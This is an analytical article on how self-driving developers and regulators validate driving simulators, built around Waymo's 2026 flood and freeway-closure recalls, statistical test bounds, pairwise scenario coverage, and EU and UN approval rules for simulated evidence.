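Engineers can check some simulations of strange events by staging the events. One of Waymo's demonstrations simulates a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*, and a tester in the same costume could cross a closed course in front of a real car. If the car starts braking 40 metres away in simulation but 15 metres away on the track, the simulated pass can't be trusted. When staging is impossible, as with a tornado, engineers can randomize every detail they had to guess. But all the variants come from the same model and may share an error, as when the learned simulators in Singh's audit almost never predicted a fall.

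Simulating a generated event, even a realistic one, gives only the probability of a crash per encounter. To calculate a crash rate per mile, Waymo also needs to know how often the event occurs on real roads.

Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in paired simulated and physical tests. She also argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators accept its results. Waabi's paired tests offer more than Waymo does, because they can expose a simulator that looks realistic but behaves incorrectly. However, the 99.7% average could come mostly from easy driving, and paired tests cannot cover events that nobody can reproduce physically.

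### The crash record

The evidence from actual service is much stronger. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes means that Waymo cars had about three over 271.3 million driverless miles, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo also reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. The reduction was much larger at intersections, where Waymo cars were in 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404, than in front-to-rear crashes, where they were in 88 instead of an expected 169.

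The human benchmarks come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day and pools every software release.

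The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Many of these reports describe contacts too minor for a human driver to report, so the researchers kept only crashes that would probably have gone to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, but the two analyses treat the crash reports differently and still agree closely on injuries.

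IIHS's and Waymo's results agree less well on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026), which reports the IIHS figure, suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain why it is so low. Both figures may be right, because they measure different outcomes over different periods, but the result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. IIHS's main criticism is that the data are incomplete. As Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains, the federal reports do not include mileage and only Waymo provides it voluntarily, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors.

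Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether Waymo's cars are safe in a newly opened city. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without one, which it lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, but a fleet no safer than them would still have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes. Waymo would need to drive nearly 14 million miles without a serious crash to rule out, at 95% confidence, that its cars are no safer than human drivers.

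### Why a good average does not validate the simulator

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its release process as a whole has worked on the surface streets where it has operated. But an average crash rate can hide a rare, dangerous condition, just as the warehouse robot's average hid the wet ramp. Suppose the cars meet a hazard on one mile in a million and have a 1 in 50 chance of an injury crash on each such mile. Their injury crash rate on those miles would be about 30,000 times the fleet's average, yet the hazard would account for only about five of the fleet's roughly 183 injury crashes.

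The record does not show that the simulator is accurate either, because other parts of the process may have prevented crashes. Supervised driving may have exposed faults that the simulations missed, and cautious limits on weather or mileage may have kept the cars away from conditions that the simulator modeled inaccurately.

Validating the simulator requires comparing its predictions with what happened. If Waymo predicted two injury crashes per million miles and the actual rate was 0.67, the service would be safe, but the prediction would be three times the actual rate. Favarò and colleagues say that monitoring after each release reveals whether performance matches the predictions behind the approval, so Waymo can make this comparison internally. It publishes the observed crash rates but not the predicted ones. Outsiders could check the simulator's accuracy if Waymo also released the predictions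 it finalized before each launch, broken down by city, crash type and weather.

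## Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes: conditions Waymo removed from service in 2026

In 2026, Waymo withdrew its cars from two conditions it had earlier approved. It excluded roads at risk of flooding, and it repeatedly restricted freeway driving because its cars kept entering closed lanes. Both problems were hard to foresee from the crash record because the flooded car was empty, the closed-lane incidents caused no reported collisions, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

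### The flood in San Antonio

On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into a creek, but nobody was hurt.

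Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On higher-speed roads, a car that detects a potentially impassable flooded lane "may slow but not stop". The recall covers all 3,791 driving systems in Waymo cars that could operate without a driver at the time. Waymo left the report's section on the cause blank.

The car had detected the water, so at least part of the error was in how the policy responded. A simulator that bypasses the sensors and gives the policy the water's location could have exposed that error, if the scenarios had included a flooded 40 mph road. The filing doesn't mention simulation, so it is unknown whether anyone tested one.

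Waymo's February demonstration of its World Model included a flooded cul-de-sac, but that example doesn't show what the company's simulation campaign covered. Waymo may have tested thousands of floods or only a few. Even a perfect result in the cul-de-sac would be weak evidence about this defect, because cars drive slowly in cul-de-sacs.

### Keeping cars away from floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to avoid times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The filing describes the newly excluded conditions as "additional", so Waymo apparently already had some flood limits that were too loose.

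The restriction reduced exposure, w(c), but did not change the failure probability, p_real(c). Suppose the cars would meet 100 impassable floods on fast roads in a year and drive into half of them. If the weather controls keep the cars away from 90 of these floods, the number of cars that drive into one falls from 50 to five, but a car that meets a flood still has a one-in-two chance of driving in.

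Keeping cars off flooded roads depends on prediction. A car can't see from several streets away that a dip in the road is under water, so the operator has to close roads to its cars based on signs such as heavy rain or a history of flooding. This takes many dry roads out of service and still misses flooding from a burst water main.

A permanent remedy would change the policy's behaviour. Waymo told the regulator it was developing one, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it in a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In late November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cited the flood recall as a case in which Waymo had restricted service instead of fixing the software. This suggests the permanent fix was still missing, but a passing comparison is weak evidence.

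Navarro and Clayton report that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier in April, before the April 20 incident. After the second incident, Waymo stopped carrying riders in the city while it reviewed its flood procedures. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the company also reviewed other situations involving high speeds and impassable water. On May 22, a month after the restriction, Claims Journal reported that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods. The new weather controls had apparently not kept the cars away from every flood.

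### Testing combinations of conditions

The defect concerned flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. A driving policy can handle flooding and higher speeds separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose a car brakes at a fairly gentle 4 metres per second squared. It needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and 40 metres to stop from 40 mph. If it recognises deep water 30 metres ahead, it stops in time from 25 mph, but from 40 mph it enters the water at about 20 mph. The car would still pass separate tests on a flooded 25 mph street and a dry 40 mph road. Braking distance may not have been the problem in San Antonio, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

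Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. With 20 factors, such as water depth, speed limit and light, and five values for each, the number of full combinations is

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

Software testers often use pairwise coverage instead. They choose scenarios so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. The number of pairs of values is only

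(20 × 19 / 2) × (5 × 5) = 190 × 25 = 4,750

For example, three factors with two values each give eight combinations, but four scenarios are enough to include every pair of values.

| Scenario | Road surface | Speed limit | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 25 mph | Day |
| 2 | Dry | 40 mph | Night |
| 3 | Flooded | 25 mph | Night |
| 4 | Flooded | 40 mph | Day |

Scenario 4 will expose the defect if the policy always fails on flooded 40 mph roads, but the policy will pass all four scenarios if it fails there only at night.

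The saving grows with the number of factors because each scenario includes many pairs. With 20 factors, one scenario contains 190 of the 4,750 pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 25 scenarios, since any two factors have 25 pairs of values and a scenario can include only one of them. A well-designed set needs no more than 50. Fifty scenarios chosen at random would miss about 13% of the pairs, or roughly 600.

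Pairwise coverage misses many combinations of three values. There are 142,500 such combinations, and 50 scenarios can include at most 57,000 of them. A developer could therefore report 100% pairwise coverage after testing no more than 40% of the three-value combinations. If a failure requires a flood, a fast road and darkness, the test set may not include that combination.

One part of a scenario can also hide a failure that another part would cause. Suppose the only scenario with a flooded 40 mph road also has a stopped lorry just before the water. The car stops for the lorry and passes the test, although it would have driven into the flood if the lane had been clear. If the deepest water on the developer's list is a puddle, full pairwise coverage provides no evidence about a flood.

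The coverage figure describes only the choice of scenarios. A policy could pass one run of each scenario and still have a high probability of failure. Passing 299 runs of each of the 50 scenarios (14,950 runs in total) would support a failure rate below 1% in each, but only in those 50. A sensible compromise is to test every combination of the four or five most dangerous factors and to test the other factors in pairs.

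### Freeway closures in the spring

Waymo had far more experience with freeways than with floods. Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before it began offering public rides on them in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The problems with closures began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

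On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. On June 1, the Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. A week later it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. The filing lists 13 incidents but also mentions "other events", so there may have been more. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none caused a collision or injury.

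Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is another failure that depends on a combination of conditions. A policy might stay behind a line of cones on a quiet road but cross it to avoid another hazard. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) recalled that the car began "freaking out" near a merge. If the merge contributed, the failure involved cones, another hazard and a merge, and a pairwise test set could have left out that combination of three.

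### What justified the return to freeways

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. By June 29, it had updated every car capable of driverless operation. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and arranged for its remote staff to give more help to cars that entered one.

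The filing describes these changes but contains no test results. It omits the number of simulated closures, closed-course trials and supervised freeway miles, as well as any error rate Waymo considered low enough to resume service. Waymo's published release process includes all three kinds of testing, so the company probably used them here. But outsiders can't tell how the engineers chose which closures to simulate or how much physical testing the simulations replaced.

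The dates are little help in determining whether Waymo tested the remedy mainly in simulation or on the road. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, still described the remedy as under development, and cars returned to freeways eight days later. That is enough time to simulate thousands of closures, but supervised cars would probably encounter far fewer real ones, although Waymo may have begun testing the software on the road before it updated the fleet.

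Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Waymo had simulated 100 closures and the policy had entered none of them. By the zero-failure rule, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

At an error rate of 3%, a policy would enter about 30 closed lanes in 1,000 real encounters. A policy with a 1% error rate would enter about ten, but it would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. To support a rate of no more than one in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 simulated closures without an error.

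All these figures assume that the simulator is accurate, that the simulated closures are a random sample of real ones, and that the engineers did not use the same closures to develop the fix. After an incident, engineers reconstruct it, vary the details and adjust the software until it passes. This is a good way to repair a known fault, but passing those tests doesn't support the 3% bound, because the engineers have fitted the software to them. They need to set aside other closures and use them only in the final test.

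The number of different closures matters more than the number of cars that pass them. Every car runs much the same policy, so if one car misreads a layout, the next is likely to misread it too. If ten cars pass each of 100 closures, Waymo has 1,000 encounters but much closer to 100 independent trials. Ten cars may enter the same closure in one night, after weeks in which none entered any. The spring incidents were grouped in this way, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May.

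Physical evidence is easier to collect for closures than for fatal crashes, because road crews close freeway lanes regularly and a trained driver can take over. If supervised cars met 40 different closures a night, they would meet 299 in eight nights, and entering none of them would support an error rate below 1% without a simulator. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 closures with no entries, or 75 nights. Simulation could shorten this testing if Waymo had first shown that its simulated cars entered the same closures as its real cars.

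Waymo could also reopen freeways in stages, first with supervised cars, then with a few driverless cars on routes without planned roadwork, and finally across the whole network. Its Safety Board can limit a release in this way. The filing shows that freeway service resumed gradually, but not whether Waymo used such stages or what results it required before starting the next one.

### The October and November incidents

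Closed-lane incidents continued after the June fix. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recall filing lists eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It is unclear whether these are the same three cars that Waymo lists under November 9 or a separate group.

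Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). By the filing's dates, three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. Like the flood restriction, the update was meant to reduce how often cars encountered the hazard, but some still did.

Also on November 6, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The June software had improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no construction zone on that part of Highway 280, the improvement would not have applied.

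The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways on November 11. The order covers the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department noted the new incidents had followed the spring's restrictions and corrective actions. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo still operates on surface streets in the state and plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

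By November 17, Waymo had also paused freeway service in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which apparently covers its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy at the end of November, so the cars were staying off freeways.

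The other recall concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries. Wilkins quotes the company calling the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology.

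The November recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, but the June recall covered only the fifth. Sixth-generation cars may therefore have started driving on freeways without a person on board after the June fix. If so, some of the evidence behind the June return came from cars with different sensors and computers from theirs. Knowing which generation was involved in each autumn incident would show whether this difference mattered.

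### False confidence or working safeguards

The incidents could mean that Waymo's tests had given it false confidence. If so, the company approved fast roads that might flood and freeways that might have closed lanes because its cars passed the tests, even though the real probability of failure was too high. It would then have made the same mistake in June, when it judged its repair good enough to resume service and its cars went on to enter at least 11 more closed lanes.

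Waymo's more favourable interpretation is that no simulation campaign can cover every combination of conditions, so a developer also needs to monitor its cars and restrict them quickly when something goes wrong. The best test of this interpretation is how quickly Waymo responded.

| Condition | First reported incident | Restriction | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods on faster roads | April 20, after an earlier flood stranding that month | April 20 | Waymo |
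| Phoenix freeway closures | April 11 | On or after April 20 | Waymo |
| Bay Area freeway closures | May 18 | May 19 | Waymo |
| Freeway closures after the June fix | Between October 1 and November 6 | November 11 in California, by November 17 elsewhere | California DMV, then Waymo |

Waymo responded quickly on April 20 and May 19. It responded more slowly in Phoenix, where five of the six cars entered construction zones eight days after the first one did. In the autumn, 11 incidents occurred, three of them after a software update, before the DMV took Waymo's cars off California's freeways. If its monitoring had worked as intended, Waymo should have acted before the DMV did.

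The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. The filings list 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026. If these were independent trials, 24 without a collision would show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per entry, which is far above any acceptable risk to a road crew. Several cars often entered on the same day, so the entries were not independent and the true upper bound is higher.

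A similar dispute surrounds an older Waymo recall. In late 2025, the company updated its software to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it. The inquiry isn't finished, but if the update did fail, the return to freeways would look more like a weakness in how Waymo tests its repairs than like bad luck.

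The public evidence on the flood case fits Waymo's reading fairly well, although the earlier stranding counts against it. The freeway case looks more like false confidence, because Waymo approved the return after a repair aimed at this problem. The simulator may not have been to blame, since Waymo may have relied mainly on physical tests or accepted a known error rate that later proved too high.

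Waymo could find out by replaying the autumn closures in its June simulator with the June software. If the simulated cars enter the closed lanes, the simulator can reproduce the failure, and the June campaign probably lacked closures of this kind. If they stay out, the engineers should test a real car running the same software at a copy of the closure on a test track. If that car enters the lane, there is a sim-to-real gap. If it also stays out, the result would point to a later software update, different hardware, or some detail of the original closure missing from the copy.

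Judging the decision to return also requires knowing what error rate Waymo predicted in June, what rate it would tolerate, and how many closures its cars later encountered. Suppose Waymo had predicted and accepted one entry into a closed lane per 1,000 encounters. If its cars encountered 10,000 closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, eight entries would be slightly fewer than the ten expected, and the dispute would be about whether the accepted rate was too high. If they encountered only 500, the actual rate would be 16 times the predicted rate.

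## What regulators and standards require before simulation counts as evidence

Waymo's recall filings describe its repairs but contain no test results. In the European Union, a manufacturer has to show its test results to an approval authority before a driverless vehicle enters service. If any of those results come from simulation, the manufacturer also has to show why the simulator can be trusted. United Nations rules will probably bring a similar requirement to many more countries in early 2027.

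### The United Nations rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their general approach comes from the UN's New Assessment and Testing Methodology, which *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) identifies as the main basis for recent regulation of automated driving.

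Under this approach, the developer lists the traffic scenarios its vehicle will meet, simulates many versions of them, repeats some on a test track, and tests the vehicle on public roads. An auditor examines how the developer manages safety, and the developer reports incidents once the vehicle is in service. These reports can reveal problems that the earlier tests missed, but only after the vehicle is operating among the public.

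The developer combines the results in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A draft guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers the credibility of simulators but adds no obligations.

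The forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a country accepts vehicles approved in another member country without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not party to it, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports, so the forum also adopted the rules as a global technical regulation.

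Draft Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 treaty, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but calls them a beginning, not the "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

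### What the EU already requires

The European Commission's 2022 regulation is in force and contains the most detailed public rules on simulated evidence. It covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. Manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, the Commission added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, including a 30 km/h speed limit, as a step towards lifting that cap for parking systems. The amendment left the rules on simulators unchanged. A separate act, described in the Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), covers valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited numbers.

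Simulation can support an approval but cannot be its only basis. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and it chooses details such as the vehicle's speed and the obstacle's position. One of the tests covers roadworks marked by signs and cones, the kind of situation behind Waymo's freeway recalls. A policy that drove into one in 50 coned-off lanes would have an 82% chance of passing ten such tests, so physical tests on this scale can reliably catch only frequent faults.

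None of the listed tests involves a flooded road. The manufacturer has to add scenarios for other "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, so flooding will be tested only if the manufacturer or the authority thinks of it.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Under that rule, the warehouse robot that was safe on average but kept falling on the wet ramp would fail.

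### How an authority assesses a simulator

The regulation applies to the whole toolchain, meaning all the programs and models that together produce a simulated result. The assessment ends by defining "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". This envelope is separate from the driving policy's. A policy may be safe in snow even though the simulator is useless there, or the simulator may be useful in snow even though the policy is unsafe there.

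1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and how accurate it needs to be. A simulator needs closer examination if its errors could injure someone and its results strongly influence the approval.
2. **Models and data.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced evidence and links each result to its version. It also records which physical data it used to adjust and check the models. If a simulation includes randomness, engineers have to be able to repeat a run exactly.
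3. **Staff.** The manufacturer shows that the people who check the simulator, and those who use it, have suitable training. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of their expertise with its own.
4. **Verification.** Engineers look for programming mistakes, estimate numerical errors and vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most. This shows whether the program solves its equations correctly, but not whether they are the right equations.
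5. **Validation.** Engineers compare simulated and physical results using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. They can validate parts such as the brakes and sensors separately, or the complete system.
6. **Uncertainty.** Engineers estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the model's settings and its structure, then calculate how much all this could change the results. The manufacturer adds a safety margin to match.

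The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority examines the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

### A braking model inside and outside its tested range

Suppose engineers model emergency braking with a delay *t* of 0.4 seconds, followed by a constant deceleration *a* of 8 m/s². From a speed *v*, the car's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

On a dry track, testers make ten physical stops from each of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The model predicts stopping distances of 7.7, 17.6 and 31.4 metres, and the measured distances are about 3% longer. The manufacturer had set a tolerance of 5%, so the model passes.

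The delay and the deceleration are also uncertain. If their standard deviations are σ_t = 0.05 seconds and σ_a = 0.3 m/s², and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the stopping distance is approximately

σ_d = √[ (v·σ_t)² + (v²·σ_a / (2a²))² ]

The engineers add 3% to each simulated braking distance, then a margin of two standard deviations. The table shows the model used at a speed between the tested ones, at a higher speed, and on a wet road. For the wet road, they guess a deceleration of 6 m/s², but the car reaches only 4.5 m/s². When the car brakes from 100 km/h, the brakes heat up and the average deceleration drops to 6.5 m/s².

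| Stop | Simulated distance | With correction and margin | Physical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, dry | 24.0 m | 26.9 m | 24.8 m |
| 100 km/h, dry | 59.3 m | 65.7 m | 70.5 m |
| 60 km/h, wet | 29.8 m | 33.6 m | 37.5 m |

Using the model at 60 km/h is reasonable because braking normally changes smoothly between 50 and 70 km/h. It would be risky if the brake controller switched to another mode at 55 km/h. A few physical stops from 60 km/h that the engineers had not used to adjust the model would show whether it is accurate at that speed.

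At 100 km/h, the margin is too small because it covers errors in the delay and the deceleration but not a mechanism missing from the simulator. With an obstacle 68 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time even with the margin added, while the physical car hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. In the wet-road case, the speed is within the tested range, but the engineers have not tested that surface. They can either test on wet roads or exclude them from the simulator's envelope.

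The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate structural uncertainty. But a second brake model would reveal the problem at 100 km/h only if it accounted for heat.

Validating the brake model does not show whether the car would notice the obstacle. A camera model could pass its own tests at 60 km/h and still miss a grey car in heavy spray. Validating the complete system therefore gives better evidence than validating only its parts, although the regulation accepts either.

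It requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, which is impossible to guarantee. For example, no number of braking tests on dry roads can ensure that the simulator will perform the same way on ice. A manufacturer can only give a physical reason to expect similar behaviour, and then test whether that reason holds.

### Where the rules give numbers

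The EU regulation has precise limits for some driving situations, but none for how closely a simulator must match reality.

| Question | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| When must a car avoid a vehicle that cuts in? | Fixed by a formula |
| When must it avoid a pedestrian in plain view? | At up to 60 km/h in urban and rural driving, if the pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h |
| What if the pedestrian was hidden? | Cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
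| What overall death rate is acceptable? | Suggested: one per 10 million hours of operation |
| How closely must simulation match physical tests? | The manufacturer sets a threshold and justifies it |
| How many physical tests must validate a simulator? | No number |
| How large must the safety margin be? | No number |

For a car whose occupants are seated and belted, the cut-in rule corresponds to

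minimum time to collision = v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a short delay. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the result is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 13 metres. The car has to avoid a collision if the gap is larger, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Manufacturers can depart from these values if they document their reasons and support them with data from vehicles in service.

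The suggested death rate is much harder to check. Supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death under the zero-failure rule, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving nonstop. A manufacturer has to rely instead on simulation, less serious events or experience with similar vehicles, so checking a precise target depends on a simulator whose accuracy has no fixed minimum.

This freedom is justified because a 5% error in stopping distance may be harmless at 20 km/h in a car park and fatal on a fast road, so a single threshold would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others. But it also means two authorities could judge the same simulator differently. Governments are now discussing whether to let virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that after a workshop in May 2026,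 governments still had to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. A later GlobalAutoRegs summary lists the same points as unresolved.

### Safety cases and American practice

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/TS 5083, an international specification for automated driving, both center on the safety case. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) explain in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that UL 4600 calls for claims supported by reasoning and evidence about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on design and testing, with risk criteria, measures for validation and monitoring after launch.

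In the braking example, the developer might claim that the car can stop for a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 70 km/h on dry asphalt. The track tests and simulations would be the evidence, and in the argument the developer would explain why results at three speeds support a claim about all the speeds between them. UL 4600 also covers tool qualification, so the developer has to justify relying on the simulator. The EU's credibility assessment could supply much of that justification. A reviewer would then look for conditions in which the claim could be false, such as worn tyres or a full load.

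In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the software beforehand, but it can require a recall when a defect appears. California also requires permits with stated operating conditions, which allowed it to bar driverless Waymo cars from its freeways in November 2026. Waymo's twelve internal criteria resemble a safety case.

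Recalls are based on what happened on real roads, so they don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, but they come after the public has been exposed to the hazard. The EU procedure comes earlier but relies more on prediction. American practice could move closer to the UN approach. In January 2026, the US representative said the government would publish the draft global regulation for comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Such a regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

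### A freight village in simulation

Germany first approves a driverless vehicle together with its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. A second approval covers the specific area where the vehicle will operate, and the authority has to check that real conditions there fit the ODD. Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles*, report that simulation does not yet have a role in this second approval. They tried using it for that purpose in the AUTOGVZ project, which aims to run automated container lorries in a logistics district in Bremen.

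The lorries would travel about three kilometres between a rail depot and two packing stations. The researchers modelled the roads from OpenStreetMap and city land records, and generated traffic from vehicle counts at nearby junctions. They placed virtual cameras, lidar and radar on a lorry. If enough camera pixels or laser points landed on another vehicle, they assumed the lorry would detect it. They did not include a driving policy, because the vehicle approval is supposed to cover driving behaviour.

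At one junction, the automated lorry has to cross a priority road. In the simulation, another lorry waiting to turn left completely blocked its view of the traffic about three times an hour, always for less than 30 seconds, so Hartmann and colleagues expect little disruption if the automated lorry waits. They also used weather records to estimate that a vehicle that cannot drive on snow or ice would be out of service for about 15 days a year, the average number of days when Bremen stays below freezing. This may be too low, because the temperature drops below zero at some point on about 71 days a year, and roads can be icy on some of those days.

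The study shows how simulation can find a difficult junction before anyone equips a lorry with sensors, but it falls far short of the EU's validation requirements. Hartmann and colleagues report no comparison with physical drives, and they assumed the detection thresholds. The route with the blocked view had no traffic counter of its own. The traffic model leaves out cyclists and pedestrians, and the first analysis omits roadworks. The researchers reasonably describe the method as suitable for an initial assessment, but they do not quantify the physical testing it saved.

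Some of the missing validation would be easy. The researchers could use a camera at the junction to count blocked views for ten hours and compare the total with the 30 or so that the simulation predicts. Checking the sensor thresholds would take more work, but a human could do it by driving a lorry fitted with the planned sensors along the route.

### Standards for legged robots

No rules for legged robots are comparable to the EU's rules for simulators. The most relevant project is ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, so experts were still reviewing the text. Work on a European version, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January.

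According to the proposal for the standard, quoted by ISO, existing standards are not enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. A revised ISO 13482 had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to ISO. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather of ASTM also criticises existing standards for overlooking dynamic stability.

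Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a humanoid needs power to balance and may fall on someone without it. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the robot can stay upright and whether it can get into a safe position when something fails.

The published scope of ISO 25785-1 does not mention simulated evidence of stability, and no published legged-robot standard is known to accept it. ASTM's draft push test is physical. The scope of ISO 25785-1 also covers only workplaces closed to the public, so the standard would not cover a robot in a shop or a home.

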